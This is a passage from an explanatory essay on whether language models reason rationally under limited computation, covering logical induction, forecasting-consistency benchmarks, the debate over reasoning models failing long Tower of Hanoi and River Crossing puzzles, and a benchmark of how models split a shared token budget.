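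Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. They also prove that any logical inductor's beliefs become fully consistent in the limit, and that a logical inductor learns many patterns long before it could verify each case. For example, if a program only produces outputs in a certain range, a logical inductor learns this without waiting for every run to finish. It also learns its own current probabilities, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

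The algorithm simulates the traders. Each day it adds one more strategy from a list of all the efficient ones, and it gives each a limited budget. It combines their trades into those of a single firm, then searches by brute force for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing that day. The permitted gain halves each day, so the total stays bounded. This is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm doesn't choose which questions to work on, and the known guarantees on how quickly it learns are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a particular task.

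The theory also can't be used to judge whether a particular language model is reasoning well. It rules out only unlimited profits, which no finite record can show. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. On one of those days, it could assign probability 1 both to a program outputting 0 and to the same program outputting 1.

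### Testing whatever promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. Another reason it gives for rejecting logical omniscience is that the assumption creates contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent, as in games where other players predict its actions.

In each round t, the agent picks an option, estimates that it will earn a reward of e_t, and then receives r_t. The agent must not keep overestimating. As the number of rounds T grows, the average overestimate

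(1/T) × [(e_1 − r_1) + … + (e_T − r_T)]

must not stay above zero by any fixed amount.

The agent must also consider hypotheses, which are efficiently computable rules that recommend an option and predict a reward for it. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects from its own choice, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of its predictions.

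Suppose that each round offers either a certain 4 or a ticket that pays 10 if some long calculation gives an even number. The agent can't finish the calculation in time. Half of the tickets win, so they pay 5 on average. If the agent always takes the 4, a hypothesis can recommend the ticket and promise 4.9. The tickets pay more than that on average, so the agent has no grounds to reject the hypothesis. It could raise its own estimate to 4.9 and keep taking the 4, but then it would overestimate by 0.9 each time. To meet both conditions, it has to earn about 4.9 or more on average, which means taking the ticket in most rounds. If only 30 per cent of tickets won, each test would pay 1.9 less than promised on average, and the agent could go back to the certain 4. It would still have to test the tickets occasionally, but the tests could become so rare that they hardly affected its average.

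Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for games between such agents. (Game theorists use this name for results that show many different patterns of play can be stable.)

This theory doesn't directly require consistent beliefs. An agent can contradict itself about anything that has no effect on its choices or its estimates of their rewards. The theory's standard applies to the long run, so a finite test can't strictly refute the claim that an agent meets it. But we can measure how much an agent overestimates its rewards on average. If a coding agent expects to succeed on 90 per cent of a thousand tasks and succeeds on 60 per cent, its average overestimate is 0.3. Continued overestimates of that size would be good evidence that the agent doesn't meet the standard.

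### Which contradictions do limits excuse?

Bounded optimality gives a more practical test, under which a contradiction counts against a program if another program on the same machine could have avoided it and done better overall. Whether such a program exists depends largely on how much computation it takes to find the contradiction.

| Inconsistency | Work needed to find it | Do limits excuse it? |
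|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for A and not-A that don't add up to 1 | A second forecast and one addition | No, unless the budget covers only one forecast |
| A circle among 1,000 comparisons, such as A above B, B above C and C above A | Following each comparison once | Rarely |
| Two incompatible forecasts somewhere among 1,000 | Up to 499,500 comparisons | It depends on the budget |
| A contradiction spread across statements built from 138 propositions | Up to 2^138 rows by truth table | Often, if there is no shortcut |

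A set of beliefs can therefore be large and still be easy to check, but the difficulty also depends on how much computation each comparison takes. An ordinary computer can make half a million comparisons in well under a second if the relationships between the forecasts are already coded into the program. A language model that has to read each pair to see whether the two forecasts could conflict would need about 500 million tokens for the same number of comparisons, at 1,000 tokens per pair.

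A model asked two questions in separate conversations can't compare its answers, but the harness can request both forecasts and combine them. If the model assigns probability p to A and q to not-A, the harness can report (p + 1 − q)/2 for A and one minus that for not-A. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.45 and 0.55. So if the operator can run both forecasts, limits on computation don't excuse this inconsistency in the system as a whole.

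A system's limits are also a poor excuse for a contradiction once someone has pointed it out, because the system no longer has to find it. Deciding which belief to give up may still take a lot of work.

### Rationality tests designed for people

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave models tests that researchers had developed for people. The tests cover psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective rationality. The models filled in questionnaires, solved reasoning problems and played games against copies of themselves. Zhou and colleagues compared the scores with published human results.

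The larger and newer models generally did better. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v2.5 and the larger Qwen models beat the human average on scientific reasoning and on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which contains puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. They were also less prone than people to most of the decision-making biases tested. People did better at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. In game theory, only Google's text-bison (0.78) beat people (0.72), and the smallest model scored 0.36. Almost all the models did better than people in games that reward cooperation and coordination. Many of these models were already old when the benchmark came out, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

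The benchmark's design also limits what we can learn from it. One questionnaire gives a model a higher score for answering that it enjoys difficult thinking, but this only shows how the model describes itself. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may have been in the models' training data, in which case a right answer could be memorized.

The benchmark's scoring of games also conflicts with what we know about limited players. When the Prisoner's Dilemma lasts a known number of rounds, the benchmark treats a higher rate of defection as more rational. But Neyman's theorem shows that players with limited memory can have an equilibrium in which they nearly always cooperate. The part on collective rationality, though, gives models higher scores for cooperating in a version of the game with no fixed end. A general tendency to cooperate can therefore lower a model's score in one domain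 and raise it in another.

Some of the questions do test consistency that takes little computation. A person commits the conjunction fallacy by judging "A and B" more probable than A alone, although it can't be. GPT-4o and the other leading models were less susceptible to this fallacy than people. However, the classic version of the test shows both statements side by side, whereas a forecaster usually gets related questions separately.

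### Forecasters that contradict themselves

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for the probabilities of real events, one question per query. They checked the answers against ten rules. For example, a forecaster should give the same probability to two wordings of one question, and P(A) × P(B given A) should equal P(A and B).

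They measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a standard kind of automated market. If the model gives p to A and q to not-A, the violation is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 0.1 more than 1, and their V is about 0.01. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.1 less than 1, but their V is about 0.06, because errors of the same size count for more when one probability is close to 0 or 1. Small differences are normal, so Paleka and colleagues count a failure only if V is at least 0.01.

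By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation test on 58 per cent of question pairs from prediction markets and 52 per cent of pairs from news articles. It also gave inconsistent answers when questions were reworded without changing their meaning, in 56 per cent of cases from prediction markets and 53 per cent from news articles, so the word "not" may not be the main problem.

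Consistency can be useful evidence about accuracy before anyone knows the outcomes. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Among the forecasters tested, violations of the rule about P(B given A) correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For violations of the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke the negation rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

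A forecaster can also be consistent without being informative. If it assigns 50 per cent to every event, it passes the negation and rewording tests, but its Brier score is 0.25 whatever the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts the model's forecasts to remove the trader's profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

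One round of correction may not even remove violations of the rule it targets. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it and 0.7 to a rewording of that. If the system averages each forecast with the next, the first two become 0.55 and 0.65, which are still 0.1 apart. Further rounds help, but each one doubles the number of forecasts the system needs, so four rounds take 16.

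In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that a newer system still had the problem. They gave GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, access to news searches and tested it on 1,587 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. For each question, another model wrote the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one had to happen, and a series of broader or narrower versions. A narrower version can't be more likely than a broader one, so a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5 per cent of the vote than by at least 1 per cent.

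The average squared error on opposite pairs was 0.047, which is what a forecaster would get if its two probabilities always added up to about 0.22 more or less than 1. For sets of alternatives it was 0.224, equivalent to a gap of about 0.47. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts in each group together, given the original forecasts and GPT-5.1's reasoning. This reduced violations of the three kinds of rule by 82 to 90 per cent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 per cent.

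Yuan and colleagues emphasise that making forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. When they asked a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every violation but worsened the Brier score by 4 per cent. However, a simple mathematical correction, which replaces the forecasts with the nearest set that obeys the rules, also removed every violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8 per cent. This is strong evidence against excusing GPT-5.1's inconsistencies as necessary for accuracy, at least when the operator can pay for a few extra forecasts per question.

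The correction works only if someone already knows how the questions are related. In this experiment, the related questions were written for the purpose, but a company with thousands of separate forecasts would first have to find the ones that could conflict. Yuan and colleagues say that time and expense kept them from applying their method to large numbers of related forecasts, so a contradiction in a collection of that size would be easier to excuse.

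## Why do reasoning models fail on long puzzles?

Some puzzles take thousands of moves to solve even though each move is easy to choose. Researchers can make them longer without changing the rules and check every move with a short program. In June 2025, a team at Apple used four such puzzles to test reasoning models, which generate reasoning tokens before they answer. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported that accuracy fell to zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, although the models were usually far below their token limit. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the models had stopped writing rather than failed to reason.

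### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't move until its new peg is empty and nothing is on top of it, so the other n − 1 disks must all be on the spare peg. The shortest solution therefore moves n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk once, and moves the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves,

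T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, because one disk takes 1 move and each added disk doubles the count and adds 1. Two disks take 3 moves, three take 7, four take 15, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

The number of moves needed grows more slowly in the other three puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

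Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to use fewer near the size where their accuracy collapsed. This drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

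Solution length did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

### Lawsen's objections

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came out within days. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he later told people that the paper was a joke full of errors. Its main points are easy to check, though, and some are right.

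River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The first version of Apple's paper included such cases and scored every answer to them zero, so even a correct answer that the puzzle was impossible would have failed.

Lawsen also calculated how many disks fit within the token limit. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for about 6,400 moves. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, while thirteen need about 82,000. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, thirteen disks would fit. Reasoning tokens can reduce the number of disks that fit, because Apple's prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution. A model that wrote the list for twelve disks once in its reasoning and once in its answer would exceed 64,000 tokens.

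The comment originally put the ceiling much lower because it assumed a model would write out the whole list again after each move. Eight disks would then take about 326,000 tokens. Lawsen dropped this assumption after readers pointed out that models don't do this. However, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also treats the token requirement as growing in this way.

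The corrected calculation puts the limit well above the eight or nine disks at which most models collapsed. Lawsen therefore argued that the models had stopped before they needed to. He cited a Twitter user's rerun in which one answer included the sentence "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". He added that models may be bad at judging how much room they have for an answer.

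Finally, Lawsen asked four models for a program that solves the puzzle with fifteen disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 328,000 tokens, but the models wrote programs in under 5,000 tokens, and nearly all were correct. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The recursive solution is also a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory. The result is good evidence that these models can state a method for the puzzle, but it doesn't show that they can carry it out.

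### Errors long before the ceiling

In a November 2025 revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models make mistakes long before they reach the token limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move comes at about move 40 of 255 (or about move 50, according to another passage in the paper). At 10 tokens a move, the model has written only about 400 tokens of its final list by then. The whole list would take about 2,550 tokens, or 4 per cent of the limit.

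This is a strong reply to the claim that models merely cut their answers short. An answer that stopped early would be correct up to that point, but these contain illegal moves. A model might also stop reasoning too early and then write a careless list of moves. The fall in reasoning tokens is consistent with that, and so is the finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. If it had the same small chance of an error on every move, the first error should come at about the same point in both puzzles.

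The revision dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The appendix explains that River Crossing changes at six pairs because the best boat size becomes four, but it doesn't say plainly that the dropped River Crossing puzzles were impossible. According to the appendix, most of the models already failed with three pairs, usually at about move 4. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, which is too short for the token limit to matter.

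Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the failures came from the randomness in how models usually pick each token. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it failed at eight disks, where it had scored 18 per cent with random choice. So randomness was not the main cause of the collapse, although the most likely token can still be a mistake.

The most surprising result in "The Illusion of Thinking" is that giving models an algorithm made almost no difference. If models failed because they had no method, giving them one should have helped. However, the two algorithms supplied were hard to follow without running code. The one for Checker Jumping tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution. The one for Hanoi is recursive, so a model has to keep track of which nested subproblem it is solving.

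### Asking for a few moves at a time

Asking for the solution in pieces removes the length problem. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, starting each request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. No single reply was long, so the output cap can't explain these failures. But the model still had to get all 255 moves right to solve eight disks, and nothing in the set-up caught mistakes.

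They also had two copies of the model take turns. This did worse, with failures starting at four disks. In most trials the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. That looks more like having no plan, or losing track of one, than like a mistake in applying the rules.

Their results on River Crossing were very different. When they used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. These solutions are long but repetitive. Two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back to fetch the next, so 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The model also had little trouble with a boat for two, where Apple's models had failed with three pairs. This shows that the failure was not common to all reasoning models,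 but it doesn't cast doubt on Apple's scores, because Gemini is a different model.

### How small slips can look like a collapse

A sudden fall in accuracy doesn't require a sudden change in how a model works. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up as a task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token when their total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise per token, and the other, q, is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. If q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

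a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If c is the number of moves and r is 0.000062, a value chosen only for illustration, accuracy is about 98 per cent with six disks, 63 with seven, 22 with eight and 6 with nine. Accuracy seems to collapse when plotted against the number of disks only because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

Tests of the formula used about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks included arithmetic, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi. The formula fitted most of the results well, and better than one in which each token has the same independent chance of being wrong, but it failed completely in one case. A good fit doesn't prove that the errors arise in attention, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. But it does undermine the argument that a steep drop in accuracy shows a breakdown in reasoning.

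### A million moves without an error

If slips are the problem, a system that catches them should be able to solve much longer puzzles. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

Their harness made a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The prompt gave the model all the information it needed. With an even number of disks, the solution alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, so the model doesn't have to keep track of nested subproblems.

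The harness collected answers for each move until one answer had three more votes than any other. It threw out replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because the model made many more errors in long replies.

If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, a run without voting would contain about a thousand errors. If errors are independent, the paper's formula gives voting about a one in a billion chance of choosing the wrong move, which makes the chance of any error in the whole run about one in a thousand. When 10,000 positions were each tested in two runs, no position produced an error both times. The error rate per move did not rise noticeably with more disks.

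The result shows that the number of moves is not in itself an obstacle. It doesn't show that the model could have worked out the strategy, because every prompt included it. The model also didn't have to remember the position or decide whether to continue, because the harness did both. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split up the puzzle, but their prompts, much like Apple's, gave the rules but no strategy, and they didn't use voting. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which change mattered most.

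### Mistakes that voting cannot fix

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this was true for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. They supplied a simple strategy for each puzzle and tested newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2. On Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on any move. On Checker Jumping, the models almost always got most moves right, but they got a few wrong more than half the time.

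On the hard moves, extra votes only confirm the wrong answer. When GPT-5.2 was called for one move at a time, with voting, it solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side, none with 15 and 96 per cent with 16. Length can't explain the failures at 15, because the puzzles with 16 are longer. The hard moves also differed from model to model.

In Checker Jumping, the models usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. For example, o4-mini would leave one checker out of a long row of red ones, which made the board one cell too short. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but they haven't tested this. On Hanoi, where the disks are already numbered, most errors came from choosing the wrong move.

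Giving the model more context on difficult moves recovered much of the lost accuracy. When the single-move answers disagree, the harness prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before, and settles the disputed move by a vote among these longer answers. With 13 checkers a side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76 per cent, but it also raised average token use from 1.5 million to 7 million for a puzzle of only 195 moves.

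#### Other tests from 2026

The drop in reasoning tokens doesn't occur with every newer model and puzzle. In Blocks World, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning tokens rose in proportion to the complexity of the plan. In summaries of its reasoning, the model lists the blocks on top of each one it needs, then deals with them in order. The set-up differed from Apple's, so this was not a direct rerun.

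Newer models can still fail when a single step involves a long calculation. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to recover a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, the model gets the terms found so far and some new data, and has to cancel the effect of the known terms to find the next one. Accuracy collapsed as the number of known terms grew, and it did so sooner for small models than for frontier ones. When the models could write and run code, neither small nor frontier models showed the same collapse.

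Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models use tools, which they compared to using software in an exam on integration by hand. This restriction is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model can do unaided. Under bounded optimality, however, a model with a code tool counts as running on a different machine from one without.

### Four explanations of the same wrong answer

A model may fail a long puzzle because it has no method for solving it, makes a mistake while applying one, stops when it could have continued, or misjudges how much room it has for its output. Each explanation predicts a different result in some test.

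| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Supply a method that is easy to follow | The model now solves the puzzle |
| Slips in execution | Supply the method and the position, and ask for one move | Most moves are right, and errors remain even when the reply is short |
| A choice to stop | Check the moves in an unfinished answer | Every move is correct up to the point where it ends |
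| A wrong estimate of room | State the true token limit in the prompt | The model writes more and succeeds more often |

Slips are the best-supported explanation for failures on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. The models could write a correct program, so they probably had a method, and their answers contained wrong moves rather than just ending early. In River Crossing with three pairs, an error at move 4 of 11 is too early for slips to have built up, so those models probably had no good way to search for a solution. Lawsen suggested that models misjudge how much room they have for output but didn't test this, and the prompts in Apple's paper don't mention the 64,000-token limit.

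We can use Apple's test conditions to decide which of these failures count against a model's rationality. The model could give one reply of up to 64,000 tokens, had no tools, lost no points for using more tokens, and earned a point only for a complete solution.

If the weights are free to vary, a model that has no method for such a well-known puzzle has a defective program, because other weights on the same hardware could store a method. If the weights are fixed and a clear strategy in the prompt would have been enough for the model to solve the puzzle, whoever wrote the prompt is at fault.

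Slips are easier to excuse, because checking for them uses tokens. At eight disks, the limit allowed about 250 tokens per move, enough to write out the position each time. But Pushkin and Abbé's models wrote out each position and still generally did worse in one long reply than in separate calls. Slips are harder to excuse in a whole system whose operator could have used separate calls, voting or a few lines of code. In Checker Jumping, for instance, the harness could update the board, which would remove the most common error.

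Whether stopping early is rational depends on the size of the puzzle. With fifteen disks, the full list of moves can't fit within the output limit, so writing more of them would be worthless, and the best response is to say so or offer a program. With eight disks, the list would fit many times over, and stopping gives up any chance of a point. Cutting back on reasoning isn't rational either under Apple's terms, which gave no reward for saving tokens. But a user who pays for each token and only wants to see the pattern might prefer the shorter answer.

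Models misjudge how much room they have partly because they lack information. A model that hasn't been told its limit has to guess, and a cautious guess may be sensible if other operators set much lower limits. If the prompt states the limit and the model still stops at a small fraction of it to save space, the model is at fault.

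## Do language models spend a limited budget well?

When several tasks share one token budget, a model has to choose which tasks to attempt, how long to work on each and when to give up, because tokens spent on one task can't be used on the others. It may choose badly even if it is good at solving problems one at a time.

### Six problems under one budget

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models contests of six problems, with one budget for each contest. They built 50 contests in each of three domains: olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one. A problem counts as hard if three reference models write a lot when they solve it without a budget limit. The prompt doesn't show which problems are hard. A correct answer earns one point, and a model may leave problems unanswered.

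Some models write far more than others, so each model has its own budget. The researchers first ran each model on whole contests without a limit to measure how much it normally uses. They then allowed it 20 per cent of that amount (strong pressure) or 80 per cent (moderate pressure). The budget is a number of output tokens when the model has no tools, and a number of actions, such as running a program, when it does. Text doesn't count towards the action budget.

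To estimate what a model could have scored, Wang and colleagues also ran it on each problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels. The results give a response curve for each problem, which shows the model's success rate at each level. A program then tries all 46,656 ways of giving each of the six problems one of the five levels or nothing, and picks the one with the highest expected score within the contest budget. Wang and colleagues judge the model's own choices against this allocation.

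The gap ratio is the share of the reference score that the model fails to reach in the contest. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a reference score of 3.12 and averaged 1.38 correct programs per contest under strong pressure without tools, so its gap ratio was (3.12 − 1.38)/3.12, or 56 per cent.

### What went wrong in the contests

The main results cover six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in April and May 2026. Testing each model in two settings, with two budgets and in three domains, gives 72 comparisons with the reference. The reference scored higher in 71 of them and tied with Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics with tools under strong pressure. Without tools, models averaged 1.16 fewer correct answers per contest than the reference.

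Models without tools tended to use too much of their output on the first problem. Although the problems were in random order, every model was less accurate on the sixth than on the first, at both budgets. Under strong pressure, models used 21 to 53 per cent of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 17 per cent. Under moderate pressure, they used 17 to 24 per cent.

The prompt gives the total number of tokens, but a model without tools gets no running count, so it may not detect how few are left. With tools, the harness reports how many actions remain. Even so, GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy in response to what they found. The other four models did so in 39 to 63 per cent of runs.

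Ten people read the run records to find the main cause of each miss, meaning a problem that the model failed but the reference allocation would have spent budget on. The table gives each model's most common cause and that cause's share of the misses the readers could explain.

| Model | Strong pressure | Moderate pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spent the budget elsewhere (66%) | Stopped partway (55%) |
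| Claude Opus 4.8 | Spent the budget elsewhere (59%) | Four causes, 25% each |
| GLM-5.2 | Spent the budget elsewhere (42%) | Stopped partway (38%) |
| Hy-3 | Spent the budget elsewhere (95%) | Stopped partway (38%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Started too late (40%) | Started too late (43%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Failed to finish or format the answer (27%) | Stopped partway (67%) |

In one programming contest, a DeepSeek chat model used all ten of its actions trying to fix its program for a single easy problem. The program still gave wrong answers, and the model scored zero. In separate runs, it had solved four of the other five problems with two actions each. Under moderate pressure, models more often started a problem and left it without submitting an answer, much as some models stopped early on long puzzles. Only one person read each run, so we don't know how often two readers would have agreed on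 the cause.

The length of the prompt explains little of this. Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, with a large budget. On average, the models scored 1.1 percentage points lower than when they saw that problem alone.

General capability also seemed to be a poor guide. Models within two points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score, differed by up to 60.6 percentage points in gap ratio. The largest difference was in abstract reasoning with tools under strong pressure, where GPT-5.5 had a gap ratio of 63.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 had 2.8 per cent. But GPT-5.5 had two actions for six problems and Claude Opus 4.8 had one, so they had almost nothing to allocate. Claude Opus 4.8 still averaged 3.77 correct answers, and it must have worked out most of them in text that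 the budget didn't count. The researchers had also turned off reasoning in both models.

Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between capability and gap ratio, but they had index scores for only five models. With so few, even a correlation of −0.9 was not significant. More capable models may well allocate a limited budget better, and this test would probably have missed it.

### Why the gap overstates irrationality

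Suppose a model has 10 units to spend on three problems. The problems take 2, 3 and 8 units, and spending that much solves them with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. All three would take 13 units, so the model has to leave one out. It does best by attempting the first two, which gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 correct answers on average and leaves 5 units unspent. If it starts with the hardest problem, it has 2 units left, which is enough only for the easiest. It then averages 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 correct answers, and its gap ratio is 0.3/1.7, or about 18 per cent.

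This is a mistake if the model can tell roughly how hard the problems are by reading them. But the reference allocation in *R³-Bench* uses measured success rates, which the model doesn't have during the contest. Suppose that two problems each take the whole budget, that the model always solves one and never the other, and that nothing in their wording shows which is which. The reference allocation spends the budget on the solvable problem and scores 1. The model can score no better than 0.5 on average, so its gap ratio is 50 per cent even though it has made no avoidable mistake.

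Chance also raises the reference score. Suppose a model's true success rate on a problem is 50 per cent at every budget level. After five runs at each of five levels, the level that does best by luck will have an observed success rate of about 75 per cent on average. If that level fits within the budget, the problem adds 0.75 correct answers to the reference score, although the model would really average 0.5. Chance doesn't inflate the contest score in this way, so even a model that allocated its budget perfectly would tend to score below its reference.

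The method lowers the reference score by counting a problem's full budget level even if the run finished early, and by excluding amounts between the five levels. But an allocation that researchers choose after seeing the results will nearly always beat one that a model chose beforehand, so the count of 71 out of 72 is weak evidence of irrationality.

Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile with the method. The lowest budget level is 5 per cent of natural use, so a budget of 20 per cent covers at most four problems without tools, and the reference score can't be higher than 4. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 scores 4.30 in mathematics. Wang and colleagues write that they ran each contest five times, but without tools every accuracy they give for the 50 hard problems in a domain is a multiple of 2 per cent, as it would be after a single run. Five runs would usually give some values in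 between, such as 16.4 per cent. Given these discrepancies, I wouldn't rely on small differences between models.

Dividing the budget equally is a less demanding standard because it requires no knowledge of the problems. In the example with 10 units, a model that gives up on each problem after 3⅓ units does as well as the best allocation. According to the abstract of *R³-Bench*, equal division beat the allocations chosen by three of the six models under moderate pressure without tools, though four are listed in the detailed results.

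This comparison also favours the alternative too much, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the model's 25 separate runs reached the right answer within a sixth of the contest budget. If each run had a 10 per cent chance of doing that, at least one of the 25 would succeed 93 per cent of the time.

### Making a model try every problem

Wang and colleagues also tested scheduling rules that run during the contest and don't rely on hindsight, which provides better evidence. They tried two versions on three models with tools under strong pressure. In the simpler version, the harness blocks a second action on any problem until every problem has had one. The other adds a limit on rechecking an answer that hasn't changed. In programming, both versions raised every model's average score.

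| Model | Own choices | Try every problem | Also limit rechecking | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |

In one contest that allowed seven actions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used six of them on the first two problems, never looked at the next three, and solved two in total. With both rules applied, it used at least one action on every problem and solved four.

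This is a failing by the standard of bounded optimality, because the same model did better with the same number of actions when the harness made it try every problem. The original combination of model and harness was therefore not the best available program for these contests. The researchers suggest that the rule helps in programming because compiling and testing code shows which problems deserve more work.

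In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the rules helped some models and hurt others. Models had only two or three actions for six problems in these domains, too few to try them all, so the limit on rechecking can't have taken effect. Adding it still changed the average score by up to 0.4. Differences of that size may come from chance or from the extra wording in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of 1.5 in programming is much larger.

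### Changing method as a task grows

Models sometimes change how they work when a task gets bigger. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave them puzzles about variables that can each be on or off. Each puzzle lists trials that show the state of every variable and of one output. Exactly two variables determine the output, and the model has to find them. It is given the rule that links them to the output. Under the rule AND, for example, the output is on only if both variables are on.

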